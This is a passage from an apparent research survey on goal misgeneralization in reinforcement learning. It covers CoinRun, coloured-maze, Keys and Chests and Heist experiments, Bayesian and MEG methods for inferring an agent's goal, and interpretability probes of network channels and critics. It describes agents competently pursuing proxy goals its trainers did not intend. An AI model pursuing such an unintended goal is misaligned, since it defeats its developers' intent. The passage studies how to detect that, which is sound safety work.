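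The agent appeared to have learned to pursue yellow things rather than lines in particular. Whether that is a misgeneralized goal depends on what the designers intended, since a reward for reaching yellow lines is consistent with either goal. The experiment is more useful for choosing between these two goal attributions, and the result seemed to clearly favour colour.

Ramanauskas and Şimşek (2023), in *Colour versus Shape Goal Misgeneralization in Reinforcement Learning*, checked what the agent could see. The game draws each maze at 512 by 512 pixels and then shrinks it to 64 by 64 for the network. In a sample of 100 levels, this made the line vanish about half the time and the gem about 20% of the time. They therefore call the original result "relatively weak".

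A rough calculation shows how much of it survives. Suppose that an agent with no preference chooses evenly when it can see both objects, goes to the visible one when it can see only one, and is equally likely to stumble on either when it can see neither. The gem is visible in 80% of levels and the line in 50%, so this agent reaches the gem first in

$$\tfrac12 + \tfrac12\,(0.8 - 0.5) = 0.65$$

of them. The fair comparison for the 89% is therefore 65%. On the same assumptions, an agent that always preferred yellow would score between 80% and 90%, depending on how often both objects vanish together, and one that always preferred lines would score between 40% and 50%. The observed figure still favours colour over shape.

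The agent may not have had a fair chance to choose by shape. When the objects remained after shrinking, each was only one to four coloured pixels, a size at which a gem and a line differ mainly in colour.

Ramanauskas and Şimşek then rebuilt the maze so that both objects were always visible. They used a small grid with pure colours and no dead ends, which cut a training run from about 40 hours on a graphics processor to 40 minutes and let them train more than 1,000 agents. They also measured how often agents reached an object by accident, much as Langosco and colleagues had done with the coin. An agent on its way to a yellow line stepped on an invisible object first in about 20% of runs, so they treated choosing an object 80% of the time as a full preference for it.

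The first 100 agents differed only in their random seed. Most strongly preferred the yellow gem to the red line, as in the original experiment, though several had no preference and still navigated well. When the researchers replaced the red line with a green one, many agents preferred the line, while others still went for the gem. Neither "wants yellow" nor "wants lines" describes all the agents.

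The proposed explanation is based on how images are stored. The network receives three grids of numbers, giving the brightness of red, green and blue at each point. Yellow is red and green together, so a network can learn to find a yellow line by using either the red grid or the green grid alone. A network that relies on red will barely detect a green line, and goes to the yellow gem. One that relies on green receives much the same signal from a green line as from the yellow line in training, and may well go to the green line. Nothing in training favours either grid, so which one the network learns to use is arbitrary.

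Ramanauskas and Şimşek tested this on black backgrounds, where a red line is invisible in the green grid. Agents that rely on green should prefer both a green line and a yellow gem to a red line. The two preferences were correlated, with an $R^2$ of 0.56, so one accounts for a little over half of the variation in the other. This is decent support, but it leaves much of the variation unexplained. One agent preferred the green line to the red line and the red line to the yellow gem, so shape seems to have mattered to it. Agents trained on a red line, which appears in only one grid, split about evenly between a yellow line and a red gem. Ramanauskas and Şimşek had expected no split and say they can't explain it.

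A goal ascribed to one network may not hold for another trained the same way with a different random seed. Of 512 agents trained to reach a white line, exactly one strongly preferred a white gem to a yellow line while remaining highly capable, so anyone who tested only that agent would have drawn the wrong conclusion about the others.

Brown and Young ran a broader test of the same kind and found the opposite preference, with shape guiding the agents' choices more than colour. They link this to earlier findings about convolutional networks, the type of image-processing network they used. Their mazes were also small and their images fairly large, which made shape easier to see. Whether such agents prefer colour seems to depend on how the experimenters draw the objects.

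Their design also let them check how consistent each agent's choices were. They tested 108 agents on all 276 pairs of 24 objects, with 100 mazes for each pair, and recorded which object the agent reached first or whether it reached neither within 200 steps. They then gave each object a score $s$ for each agent, so that the chance of choosing $A$ over $B$ was $\sigma(s_A - s_B)$, where $\sigma$ is a curve that turns any difference into a probability. Scores based on three quarters of the pairs correctly predicted the more popular object in 89.73% of the rest. Training had given the agents no reason to be consistent about pairs of objects they had never seen together, yet one ranking per agent accounts for most of what they did. This is some evidence against a jumble of unrelated responses, but it doesn't rule out a device whose responses to a few features vary in strength, since that would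 also produce a ranking.

### Keys and Chests

Langosco and colleagues used the game Keys and Chests to test whether a means that a policy needed in training had become a goal in itself. The agent moves through a maze, picks up any key it finds and opens any chest it reaches while holding a key. Each chest uses up one key, and only opening chests earns reward. Training mazes had twice as many chests as keys, so every key was useful, but test mazes had twice as many keys as chests, so half of the keys were useless.

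The agent went out of its way to collect all the keys before it opened the last chest. Sometimes it spent the rest of the episode trying to reach the keys in its own inventory, which the game displays in the top right corner of the screen. Langosco and colleagues describe its goal as collecting as many keys as possible while sometimes visiting chests. They do not report how often each behaviour occurred.

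Saying that the agent wants keys is only one way to describe the behaviour, and it is ambiguous. An agent that wanted to hold keys should avoid chests, because opening one uses up a key, whereas an agent that wanted only to pick keys up would be indifferent to chests. Other accounts also give chests a role. The agent may have learned a routine of collecting every key and then opening chests, or it may want chests and follow a fixed rule that keys are worth having, which was true throughout its training.

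| Account | Holds enough keys for every chest, but more keys remain | Has picked up every key, and chests remain | Keys but no chests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wants to hold keys | Keeps collecting | Avoids chests | Collects |
| Wants to pick keys up | Keeps collecting | No preference | Collects |
| Collects every key, then opens chests | Keeps collecting | Opens chests | Collects |
| Wants chests, with a fixed rule that keys are worth having | Keeps collecting | Opens chests | Collects |
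| Wants chests, takes keys only as needed | Opens chests | Opens chests | Ignores keys |

The experiment created the situation in the first column, and the agent's behaviour there rules out the last account. Its visits to chests count against the account that it wants to hold keys. There is little evidence to decide between the other accounts. A policy interested in keys in any of the ways these accounts describe could chase the keys shown in its inventory if it failed to distinguish a key in the maze from a picture of one it already had, so this behaviour is not proof of a craving for keys.

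No column separates the routine from the fixed rule. A better test would be a level that gives the character one key and puts a chest one step off its path, with the remaining keys far away. An agent that always collects every key first will pass the chest, while one that wants chests but overvalues keys should open it.

Overrating keys also lost the agent little reward. Langosco and colleagues trained with a discount factor of 0.999, which reduces the value of a reward by 0.1% for each step of delay. A 20-step detour to fetch a useless key would therefore reduce the value of the next chest by only about 2%. An agent that cared only about chests, but was slightly unsure whether it would need another key, would lose little by taking one. The surplus keys are therefore evidence of a departure from the best policy, but not necessarily of a strong desire for keys.

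These accounts differ on why the agent picks up a surplus key. If the agent wants keys, it takes the key as an end in itself. If it wants chests and treats every key as a step towards one, it takes the key as a means, even though the key can't help it get one.

*How does an agent with multiple goals choose a target*, a summary of a master's thesis at the University of Cape Town, reports a cleaner test of whether an agent keeps pursuing a means after it becomes useless. The agent played Heist, the game that Langosco and colleagues adapted to make Keys and Chests. In the harder levels, it has to collect a blue, a green and a red key in that order, each opening a lock, before it can reach a gem. The test maze was a cross without locks. The gem and the three keys were in different arms, so the agent could go straight to the gem. It went to the blue key first 93% of the time.

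The agent could go straight to a gem, because it did so in simple levels with no keys or locks. This makes the result stronger evidence than the surplus keys were that a policy can keep pursuing a means after it stops being useful. But the result doesn't fit a desire for keys very well. An agent that valued keys for themselves would have no obvious reason to start with the blue one rather than the nearest. The agent's order of blue, green, red, then gem matches the order in which the objects were useful in training. That looks more like a learned routine, or like the behaviour of an agent that wants the gem and acts as though the locks were still there.

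### What makes a test decisive

A test can decide between two goals only if they require different actions in it. *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (2026) formalizes a version of this condition. It takes a training objective $U$ and a rival $\tilde U$ that have the same best policies throughout training, a stricter form of the condition that makes a level non-distinguishing. The two diverge substantially if, in some situation $\tilde\sigma$ outside training, every policy that is best for $\tilde U$ does very badly by $U$.

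The paper proves that training on $U$ may then produce a capable agent that misgeneralizes in $\tilde\sigma$, because training would not penalize an agent that competently pursues $\tilde U$ in all situations.

The word "every" in the definition matters when designing an experiment. If even one of the rival's best policies also suits the original goal, the agent may follow that one, and the observer can't tell which goal it is pursuing. This happens when a randomly placed coin lands on the character's route, since running right and fetching the coin are then the same action. Such overlap is a large part of why an agent that moves right at random still gets more than half of the coins. Armstrong and colleagues' level with the coin left behind separates the two goals much more clearly than an average over 50,000 levels, many of which could not distinguish them.

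The policy must also be able to pursue each of the goals being compared. If no agent could have turned back for that coin, the standard agent's failure to do so would not have been evidence about its goal. A second agent that succeeds in the same level, as the ACE agent did, is a useful control, particularly when it needed little extra training.

The policy must also perceive the difference. This is easy to overlook because people usually watch these games at a higher resolution than the network receives. A person sees an agent turn away from a red line that may not have been in the agent's input. The same applies to account (a) in CoinRun, because moving the coin can't by itself distinguish a policy that doesn't want coins from one that can't recognize them. An experimenter would also need independent evidence of what the policy can recognize.

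### Rivals that nobody listed

Even a test that meets all of these conditions can distinguish only between goals that someone thought to compare. Langosco and colleagues grant that other goals might explain the CoinRun agent's behaviour, such as heading for "a tall, left-facing wall", but say that for their purposes it is enough that a plausible proxy exists. The permeable wall addresses that suggestion, if it means that the agent wants to stay at such a wall.

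More experiments help, but they can't distinguish every candidate goal. An experiment with two outcomes divides the candidates into two groups, so $n$ such experiments divide them into at most $2^n$. Goals in the same group remain tied, however many trials each experiment included. Running the permeable-wall experiment 10,000 times would make its result more certain but wouldn't rule out any more goals.

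The coloured maze shows how this can go wrong. The proposed explanations were colour and shape, and the evidence favoured colour. Ramanauskas and Şimşek then tried lines of other colours and found that much of the behaviour was explained by reliance on a single colour channel, which nobody had proposed. Some agents also reached an object in 38 steps on average when both objects were invisible, compared with 96 for an agent moving at random. These agents had evidently learned some way of covering a maze that doesn't depend on seeing a target, but the researchers don't know what it is.

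Broad surveys such as Brown and Young's reduce the problem because they look for a pattern across many choices instead of testing two goals picked in advance. Their results still depend on which features the experimenters vary and record. Brown and Young varied colour and shape, and averaged the results for each pair of objects over 100 mazes. If an agent went to whichever object was nearer, that average would be close to even, and the agent would appear to have no preference.

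## Comparing goal hypotheses by probability

Most of these experiments make one hypothesis about the goal more likely relative to another without ruling either out. An observer can use Bayes' rule to calculate how much more likely. The observer assigns each hypothesis a probability before the experiment (the prior), multiplies it by the probability of the observed behaviour if that hypothesis were true (the likelihood), and rescales the products to add up to one. The results are the updated probabilities of the hypotheses (the posterior).

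### Agents and devices

In *Agents and Devices*, Orseau, McGill and Legg (2018) use Bayes' rule to infer whether a system has a goal at all. They start from the philosopher Daniel Dennett's idea that people can explain a system mechanically or by treating it as a rational agent with beliefs and desires, and that each approach suits some systems better. They describe a device by its mapping from inputs to outputs and an agent by the function it optimizes.

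"It wants to reach the ground" is a poor explanation of a falling stone's behavior, because it doesn't explain why the path is a parabola. A thermostat is a borderline case, since "heat when cold" and "keep the temperature near the setting" are about equally simple. The policy network of AlphaGo, DeepMind's Go program, is purely reactive, but a mechanical description of it would be a huge list of weights, while "it wants to win at Go" is short. By this standard, the CoinRun network's lack of planning doesn't make it a device, meaning a system better described by its mechanism than by a goal.

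Langosco and colleagues built their formal definition of goal misgeneralization on this method. Let $\tau$ be a trajectory, the record of what a policy met and did in one episode. Let $\eta_{\rm agt}(R)$ be the prior probability of goal $R$ and $\eta_{\rm dev}(d)$ the prior probability of fixed policy $d$. Averaging the likelihoods over each prior gives two mixtures:

$$p_{\rm agt}(\tau)=\sum_{R} p_{\rm agt}(\tau\mid R)\,\eta_{\rm agt}(R),\qquad p_{\rm dev}(\tau)=\sum_{d} p_{\rm dev}(\tau\mid d)\,\eta_{\rm dev}(d).$$

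A policy undergoes goal misgeneralization if it earns low reward in the new environment and $p_{\rm agt}(\tau) > p_{\rm dev}(\tau)$ holds on average for its trajectories there. The posterior probability of each goal is a separate calculation:

$$P(R\mid\tau)=\frac{\eta_{\rm agt}(R)\;p_{\rm agt}(\tau\mid R)}{p_{\rm agt}(\tau)}.$$

A policy can therefore meet the definition while the posterior is spread evenly over a dozen goals.

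Computing the likelihood for a goal requires a model of how well an agent pursues it. In their test of the definition, Langosco and colleagues assume an agent that takes a best action with probability $1-\varepsilon$ and some other action otherwise, and they average the likelihood over every $\varepsilon$ from 0 to 1. Suppose each step has four available actions, only one of which is best. A 20-step path of only best actions then has a likelihood of 1/21. If only ten of the actions are best, the likelihood falls to about 4 in a trillion.

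Another popular choice makes a trajectory's probability proportional to $\exp(R(\tau))$. *Consistent Zero-Shot Imitation with Contrastive Goal Inference* (2025) explains that comparing goals requires a separate normalizing term for each one, reflecting how much reward trajectories in general would collect under that goal. Without this term, a goal that rewarded everything would score higher than all the others.

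Langosco and colleagues also mention a third option, the probability that a policy trained on $R$ would produce the trajectory, but call it intractable. If the hypothetical training used the original CoinRun levels, running past coins would oddly count as evidence for the coin goal, because training on the coin reward produced that behavior.

### Four scripted behaviours

They tested the definition in a 20-by-20 gridworld. Every accessible square was a candidate goal, and all had equal priors. The devices responded only to the type of cell in front of them. The figures below are negative log probabilities, so a lower number means a better prediction.

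| Behaviour | As agent | As device | Probability of agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Goes to the goal in its usual place | 5.7 | 20.8 | 0.9999 |
| Goes to the usual place after the goal has moved | 14.1 | 30 | 0.9999 |
| Wanders when it starts somewhere new | 72 | 69 | 0.0674 |
| Goes to the goal wherever it is | 10.5 | 30.5 | 0.9999 |

The second row shows goal misgeneralization. Its gap of 15.9, in the natural logarithms Orseau and colleagues use, means the agent mixture makes the path about eight million times more probable than the device mixture does. The third row shows a failure of capability, and the device mixture fits it only slightly better than the agent mixture. Pure guessing would score about 69 on fifty random moves in four directions, so the device mixture hardly explains the wandering either.

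Langosco and colleagues scripted these trajectories instead of taking them from a trained network, and they wrote the misgeneralizing policy to take the shortest path to a fixed square. The result shows that the definition sorts clear cases correctly. They did not run the calculation on the CoinRun policy, and they say that it quickly becomes intractable in complex environments and that a useful prior over goals is hard to define. The claim that the CoinRun policy has a misgeneralized goal therefore rests on observing its behaviour.

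Whether a system is classified as an agent or a device can also depend on the agent model. In one of Orseau and colleagues' examples, a triangle heads for one coloured balloon, then turns away before reaching it and goes to another. The device mixture scores 64.5, where lower is better. An agent mixture with a single goal per path scores 92.1, so the triangle is classified as a device. If the agent mixture allows the goal to change, it scores 30.3 and the triangle is classified as an agent. Langosco and colleagues left goal switching out, so their version could misclassify a policy that alternates between goals, as in account (e).

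The way description length is counted also favors agents. Only the goal counts towards the length of an agent description, because the observer works out the best actions, whereas a device description has to list its responses. For CoinRun, "wants to go right" already covers the jumps over saws, while "presses right" has to include a rule for each jump. Orseau and colleagues note that under one prior that penalizes long computations, this difference could make everything look like an agent. They suggest handicapping agents to compensate, for example by counting the length of the goal twice.

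### An illustrative calculation

The numbers in this example are invented, but the tests are ones Langosco and colleagues ran. The three possible goals are reaching the coin, going right and reaching the end wall, with priors of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1. These priors assume that training on coins makes a coin goal the most likely.

| | Coin | Right | Wall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prior | 0.60 | 0.30 | 0.10 |
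| After the training episodes | 0.60 | 0.30 | 0.10 |
| *Chance of passing a visible coin* | 0.05 | 0.45 | 0.45 |
| After it passes the coin | 0.14 | 0.64 | 0.21 |
| *Chance of running through the wall* | 0.50 | 0.95 | 0.05 |
| After it runs through the wall | 0.10 | 0.88 | 0.02 |

The training episodes don't change the relative probabilities of the three goals because all three predict those episodes equally well. Under the two goals that are indifferent to the coin, the chance of passing a coin is only 0.45 because the agent sometimes hits it by accident. The product for the coin goal is $0.6\times0.05\times0.50=0.015$, compared with $0.128$ for going right and $0.002$ for the wall. Dividing each product by the sum of all three gives the last row.

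Langosco and colleagues' policy ran through the wall 114 times, but those runs count as little more than one observation for comparing going right with the coin goal, because a coin-seeking network would probably do the same thing nearly every time there was no coin in sight. The 0.50 for the coin goal expresses ignorance about what that behaviour would be. Multiplying in the likelihood 114 times would favour going right over the coin by an absurd further factor of more than $10^{31}$.

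### The coin, believed to be further right

The list can now include account (d), in the version where the policy wants the coin and believes the coin is always further to the right. This account predicts the same behaviour as the goal of going right in both tests, so its likelihoods are 0.45 and 0.95. Its prior must be part of the 0.6 assigned to wanting the coin, and the next table shows two ways to divide that 0.6.

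| | Coin, no fixed belief | Coin, believed further right | Right | Wall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prior, false belief unlikely | 0.50 | 0.10 | 0.30 | 0.10 |
| Posterior | 0.07 | 0.23 | 0.69 | 0.01 |
| Prior, false belief as likely as not | 0.30 | 0.30 | 0.30 | 0.10 |
| Posterior | 0.03 | 0.48 | 0.48 | 0.01 |

The tests leave the odds between (d) and going right at their prior values, 1 to 3 in the first case and even in the second. The total probability that the policy wants the coin in some form was 0.10 in the earlier calculation. Here it is 0.30 in the first case and 0.51 in the second, although the evidence and the initial 0.6 are unchanged.

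Account (d) is a consistent reading of the behaviour, though it may look like a cheat. McGregor, timorl and Virgo (2024), in *Formalising the intentional stance 1*, attribute a goal and a belief together, as an imagined environment in which some event counts as success. A policy fits the attribution if it makes success as likely as possible in that environment, which need not resemble the real one. They show that every system has at least one such reading, possibly a trivial one, and usually many. They also show that a reading stays permissible over time if the attributed belief updates on the policy's observations and on the assumption that the policy has not yet succeeded. A coin-seeker that has run through the end wall would then be read as believing that the coin is somewhere further on.

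Description length and training history might each justify a prior between the two. Orseau and colleagues discuss a prior that halves a description's weight for every extra bit of length, and applying it to goals and beliefs would penalize (d) for the added belief. Brown and Young draw on training history, using an agent's training pipeline to predict its behaviour in new environments.

Watching the policy in training can't fill the gap. Bellot and colleagues prove a condition under which an observer who knows the agent's utility, but not its model of the world, can rule out an action after some variable has been fixed at a new value. The condition is easier to meet if that value was common in training. As the value's training probability approaches zero, the quantity that must be positive approaches $-1$, and the observer can't rule out any action. This limit applies to coins in the middle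 of a level, which never appeared in training.

*The Alignment Auditor* (2025) applies the Bayesian approach to language models and uses the width of the posterior to measure ambiguity. A wide posterior means that many reward functions fit the behaviour, which a single best guess would hide. But a posterior over reward functions alone would not distinguish (d) from (a), because they share a reward function.

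### How well a goal predicts behaviour

*Measuring Goal-Directedness* (MacDermott, Fox and colleagues, 2024) proposes maximum entropy goal-directedness (MEG), a score for a single goal. MEG measures how much better an observer can predict a policy's actions by assuming the policy pursues a given utility function than by guessing at random.

To calculate it, they take each level of utility that some policy could reach and find the policy that reaches it while being as random as possible in every other respect. This gives a range of models, from incompetent to perfect pursuit of the goal. They keep whichever model $\pi'$ best predicts the actual policy $\pi$:

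$$\mathrm{MEG}_U(\pi)=\max_{\pi'}\;\mathbb{E}_{\pi}\Big[\sum_D\Big(\log\pi'(D\mid \mathrm{Pa}_D)-\log\tfrac{1}{|\mathrm{dom}(D)|}\Big)\Big].$$

Here $D$ is a decision, $\mathrm{Pa}_D$ is the information it depends on, and $|\mathrm{dom}(D)|$ is the number of available actions. In the paper's example, a mouse can go left or right and moves towards the cheese 80% of the time. The best model's average log probability is $-0.50$ and random guessing gives $-0.69$, so the score is 0.19. A mouse that always went to the cheese would score 0.69, the maximum for two options.

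Doubling all the utilities or reversing their sign leaves the score unchanged. A mouse that always avoided the cheese would therefore also score 0.69. MacDermott and colleagues point this out and say how to add a minus sign for such cases.

A policy gets the maximum MEG score for a utility function if it is the only best policy for that function. If running right is the only best policy for reaching the coin, going right and reaching the wall in ordinary CoinRun levels, it gets the maximum for all three goals. For the same reason, MEG is poor at distinguishing means from side effects. In the earlier barrier example, where the agent can only charge or walk, always charging is the only best policy for the goal "break the barrier". The right-seeker, which breaks the barrier as a means, and the barrier-seeker, which breaks it as a side effect, therefore both score 0.69 for that goal.

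MEG can also rank goals wrongly when the observer knows the true goal. MacDermott and colleagues computed the best policy for a windy 4-by-10 grid with a cliff and a goal region, and repeated this with larger regions. With a region of length four, the policy scored 18.9 for the goal it was built to pursue, and 35.4 when an algorithm searched for the utility function that best predicted the policy. The policy always went to the nearest part of the region, so a goal confined to those squares predicted its moves better than the real goal did. Blocking the nearest squares would probably expose the mistake, but MEG covers only the situations the policy meets. MacDermott and colleagues suggest that measuring MEG under interventions might separate true goals from spurious ones, and leave that to future work.

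### Finer goals and chosen models

Rajcic and Søgaard (2025) argue in *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder* that no such measure can be objective. One objection is that an observer can always draw finer distinctions between goals. A mouse going for a piece of cheese might want that piece, any cheese, or to stop being hungry, and it might or might not still go for the cheese if it could only eat it later. Adding a condition to the description of a goal describes a different goal, and they see no general way to tell which one an agent is pursuing. The CoinRun policy might likewise want a coin, a yellow disc, or a coin before time runs out.

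They also object that a score measures how well a system fits the formal model someone chose for it, rather than a property of the system itself. MacDermott and colleagues concede much of this. They say that with a flexible enough class of utility functions, every deterministic policy gets the maximum score for a goal about its own actions. They add that a policy can score misleadingly low if the measured variables leave out what it pursues. They treat MEG as a measure of the evidence that a chosen set of variables provides.

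Some of Rajcic and Søgaard's counterexamples are weaker. In one, a mouse ends up in a black hole whichever way it goes, so moving randomly achieves the goal of getting there as well as any other policy. They doubt that MEG handles this case, but it seems to be covered by MacDermott and colleagues' proof that a policy scores zero for a goal it can't affect. The proof requires only that every policy has the same expected utility, which is true here. If the mouse also cared how soon it arrived, its choices would matter and a positive score would be reasonable.

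### Comparing stated rivals

The best reply to the two main objections is to drop the absolute measure of goal-directedness and only compare goals with each other. An observer who can't say how goal-directed a policy is, or list every goal it might have, may still be able to say that one stated goal predicts its behaviour better than another. Rajcic and Søgaard leave some room for this, accepting that the measures may be useful in practice if researchers state the assumptions clearly.

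In the illustrative calculation, the reply still works with a longer list of hypotheses. The odds of "going right" over "the wall" rise from 3:1 to 57:1, and adding (d) doesn't change them, although it lowers the probability of "going right" from 0.88 to as little as 0.48. The two hypotheses also keep their order under a different behaviour model. If policies were more erratic, so that the chances of running through the wall were 0.7 under "going right" and 0.3 under "the wall" instead of 0.95 and 0.05, the odds would still be 7:1.

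Dividing the goal more finely changes the odds more. "The wall" could mean wanting to be at the wall or wanting to reach it once, and the second goal leaves what the agent does afterwards mostly open. If an agent with that second goal has a 0.50 chance of running through, the odds fall from 57 to 1 to under 6 to 1. The comparison is between two goals only once someone specifies which wall goal they mean. Even precisely stated goals don't protect against a bad behaviour model. In the windy grid, the real goal and the narrower one were both clearly defined, and the comparison still favoured the wrong one.

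So the reply works when the rival hypotheses are definite enough to predict different actions, the tests let those actions differ, and the model of behaviour is roughly right. Arghal and colleagues note that behavioural experiments can in principle identify an agent's goal if the agent is optimal, generalizes perfectly and sees everything, and the observer can design the environments. They think language-model agents are unlikely to meet these assumptions. The CoinRun policy violates at least the assumption of perfect generalization.

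Some distinctions that make no difference to the observed behaviour still determine what a policy intends. The two coin-seekers in the barrier example both charge, and both still charge if the barrier is open from the start, so neither observation shifts the odds between them. Yet the first believes the coin is at the barrier and breaks the barrier as a side effect, while the second believes the coin is just behind it and breaks it as a means of reaching the coin. To separate them, an experimenter would have to leave the barrier intact and let the character walk as fast as it charges. Then only the second would have a reason to charge, because it would still need to break the barrier.

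## Evidence from inside the network

The two coin-seekers in the barrier example differ only in where they take the coin to be. An experimenter could tell them apart by building another level, or by looking for whatever in the network represents the coin's position and reading the position from it. Researchers have tried something like the second method with CoinRun agents, a maze agent and agents that play the puzzle game Sokoban.

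### The coin detector

In 2020, before the experiments with moved coins, a team of interpretability researchers analyzed a network trained on ordinary CoinRun levels to find out which parts of the picture raised or lowered the critic's estimate of future reward. They used attribution, which works backwards from the estimate to a layer in the middle of the network and calculates how much each part of that layer contributed. They then grouped the layer's outputs into features, many of which responded mainly to one kind of object, such as saws, enemies, walls or coins. When a coin came into view, the coin feature raised the estimate.

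The researchers who ran the moved-coin experiments tested the same published network in their altered levels, and it ran past the coins just as their own agents did. Without that test, anyone would have concluded from the earlier evidence that the network was seeking coins.

The group then repeated the attribution in the altered levels. Coins generally no longer raised the estimate, and instead of having a single feature of their own, they appeared in several, some of which mixed them with saws or coloured ground. The group thought the network was sensitive to coins in some way that depended on the surroundings, but found these results inconclusive.

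The 2020 analysis contains a hint of the same thing. During ordinary play, the network's estimated chance of success jumped from 95% to 98% for a single step because it mistook a curved yellow-brown shape in the background, next to a wall, for a coin. If every coin in training sits beside the end wall, detecting yellow curves beside walls works as well as detecting coins. One false alarm is weak evidence that the network had learned to detect yellow curves beside walls, but it fits what happened when the coins moved.

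One of the 2020 researchers pointed out several problems with the follow-up. The published network was trained on the original CoinRun, which shows the character's speed in two small squares in the corner of the screen. The altered levels came from a later version without those squares, so the coin's position was not the only change. The group also used the altered levels both to pick out the important features and to measure their effect. If the coin feature had only become weaker on those levels, it could have dropped off the list of important features while still having some influence. The pictures used to show what a feature responds to are the most extreme examples, so a feature that gives coins only a little weight can look like a coin detector.

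The same researcher also asked where in the network the coin's influence had been lost. The early layers might respond less to a coin in an odd place, or the later layers might give that response less weight. A failure in the early layers would mean that the policy didn't recognize the coin, which account (a) needs in order to explain how a policy that wants coins could run past them. A failure in the later layers would look more like indifference. The researcher guessed that both were involved, but had no doubt that the agent was best described as trying to reach the end of the level.

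### The critic's estimates

Langosco and colleagues measured the critic of their own CoinRun network more directly. They took 950 images from different stages of levels, with and without a coin in view, and averaged the critic's estimates. The estimates were much higher at the end of the level than anywhere else, and a visible coin made no significant difference at any stage. They also mapped which pixels the estimate was most sensitive to, and the end wall stood out at least as much as the coin. They did not trust the maps to show whether an object raised or lowered the estimate, since saws sometimes appeared to raise it. They also allowed that the coin might still have some influence on the estimate.

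Some of the rise in the critic's estimate at the end of a level may have nothing to do with the wall. A character near the end has fewer saws left to get past, so its expected reward really is higher. It is also closer to the reward in time, although with a discount of 0.1% per step, being 100 steps closer raises the estimate by only about a tenth. The 950 images do show that the estimate depends on the scenery, and that it is about the same at the end of a level whether or not a coin is there.

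The critic's estimate peaks just in front of the wall, while the actor runs straight through the wall. It is not obvious which of them, if either, holds the policy's goal.

There is some case for reading the agent's intentions from the critic, because it is the only part of the network whose output evaluates how well things are going. But once training is over, deleting the critic's output layer would not change any of the agent's moves. Under Ward and colleagues' definition, an intended outcome must supply the reason for an action, and a preference that affects no action can't do that.

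The estimate is also closer to a belief than to a wish, because it forecasts reward, and throughout training the reward came at the wall. On this reading, the critic has something like the false belief in account (d), that the coin is at the end. This isn't enough to support (d), because the forecast does not feed into the actor's choices. If an agent instead picked its moves by comparing value estimates, as some game-playing programs do, the estimates would be part of its policy, and with this critic it would presumably stop at the wall.

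The critic is still a clue about the actor because the two share image-processing layers. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) explains that the actor needs features useful for choosing actions, the critic needs features useful for predicting reward, and either set can come to dominate the shared layers. A wall detector that helps the critic is therefore also available to the actor, even if the actor's own layers don't use it.

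Langosco and colleagues call what the actor learned a "non-robust proxy of a non-robust proxy". The actor learned from a critic that had learned the wrong thing, and then diverged from the critic as well. They add that such a mismatch could make an agent act wrongly even if its critic had learned the true value of every situation. The mismatch is not very surprising in CoinRun, because training never covered moves beyond the wall, so nothing forced the two outputs to match there.

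### Cheese or corner

For the maze agent, there is evidence from inside the part of the network that chooses the moves. Mini and colleagues studied a network trained only on mazes with the cheese somewhere in the top-right five-by-five squares. They ran it in 10,000 random mazes with the cheese anywhere, then kept the 5,239 in which the cheese was outside that region and the routes to the cheese and the top-right corner split at a fork.

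The agent reached the cheese in 71.4% of the mazes. This seems to conflict with Langosco and colleagues' paper, which describes a maze agent that "ignores" cheese that has moved, but both descriptions may be right about different networks. That paper's agent had trained with the cheese always in the top right corner. Fifteen networks were available, trained with the cheese in regions ranging from one square to 15 by 15. Mini and colleagues found that the two trained on the smallest regions did not pursue cheese outside the top right.

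Always guessing that the agent would get the cheese was right 71.4% of the time. A statistical model that used three distances was right 82.4% of the time, with over a third fewer errors. The distances were from the cheese to the corner, and from the fork to the cheese, measured both in steps and in a straight line. The agent was less likely to go for the cheese as each distance increased.

Unlike the other two distances, the straight-line distance is irrelevant to how long the trip takes, because of the walls. Mini and colleagues take its influence as a sign that cheese attracts the agent by being visibly close, but the evidence for this is thin. Leaving that distance out lowers the model's accuracy by only 0.7 of a percentage point, and when they checked thirteen of the networks, its effect was zero in three and had the opposite sign in one. The other two distances had the same direction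 of effect in all thirteen.

The choice is predictable, so it isn't random, but this doesn't establish that the agent has two goals. An agent that wanted only cheese, but had trouble spotting it in places where it had never seen any, could behave in much the same way. Ruling this out requires some idea of what the network registers.

A convolutional network represents an image as a stack of grids, called channels, each of which marks where some pattern occurs. About halfway through this network there are 128 channels, each a 16 by 16 grid of numbers. Mini and colleagues inspected them by eye and found 11 in which activity appears at the cheese's location and moves with it. So the network does register cheese outside the training region, at least at this stage of the processing.

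To test whether these channels affect the agent's moves, they ran the network on one maze and, partway through, replaced the 11 channels with those from a run on another maze. The most likely move at the fork changed in 40% of cases when the cheese was in a different place in the second maze, and in 11% when it was in the same place.

The comparison is informative because any transplant of this kind might disturb the network. The 11% also shows that the channels carry some information besides the position of the cheese. Even if the channels held all the network's information about cheese, the 40% could hardly have been 100%, because the new position may lie in the same direction from the fork as the old one, and the agent sometimes heads for the corner regardless of where the cheese is.

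Another check gave a weaker result. Taking the 11 channels' values from a maze with randomly placed cheese changed the agent's action probabilities by 1.26%, averaged over every free square in 30 mazes. Taking them from a maze with the cheese in the same place changed the probabilities by 0.88%. For 11 other channels chosen at random, the figures were 0.54% and 0.60%. Mini and colleagues had expected a larger gap if the original 11 channels only tracked cheese. They note that an average doesn't show whether the changes are spread thinly or concentrated in a few important squares. Most squares in a maze are not forks, so averaging probably dilutes the effect somewhat.

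The researchers could also redirect the agent by setting one of the 32,768 activations at that stage, in a cheese channel, to a high value. The agent often went to the matching part of the maze and ignored the real cheese. This worked best for places near the usual path to the corner.

To measure the effect, they removed the cheese and calculated how likely the agent was to take each correct step towards the chosen square. The average was 0.647 per step, and it rose to 0.695 when they edited all 11 channels. At 0.65 per step, an agent would follow a ten-step route without a wrong move only about once in 75 tries, though it could still arrive after a detour. Placing real cheese on the square worked better than either edit, so the network must have other ways of tracking cheese that they did not find.

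The activation edit that Mini and colleagues describe as retargeting the policy may have changed only where the agent takes the cheese to be, and not its goal. One of their experiments supports this reading. They recorded how the network's activity differs between a maze with cheese and the same maze without it, and subtracted that difference while the agent was choosing its moves. The agent became much less likely to go for the cheese, and often behaved as if the cheese had been removed. The same subtraction worked in a different maze only if the cheese was within about two squares of its original position. A general desire for cheese shouldn't depend on where the cheese is, so the subtracted activity looks more like the information that there is cheese in a particular place.

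To adjust the attraction of the corner separately, the researchers added the difference in activity between a maze with an open path to the extreme top right and the same maze without one. This made the agent more likely to go to the corner. Subtracting the cheese difference at the same time produced both effects. But adding the cheese difference did not make the agent go for cheese more often, and subtracting the corner difference did not keep it away from the corner.

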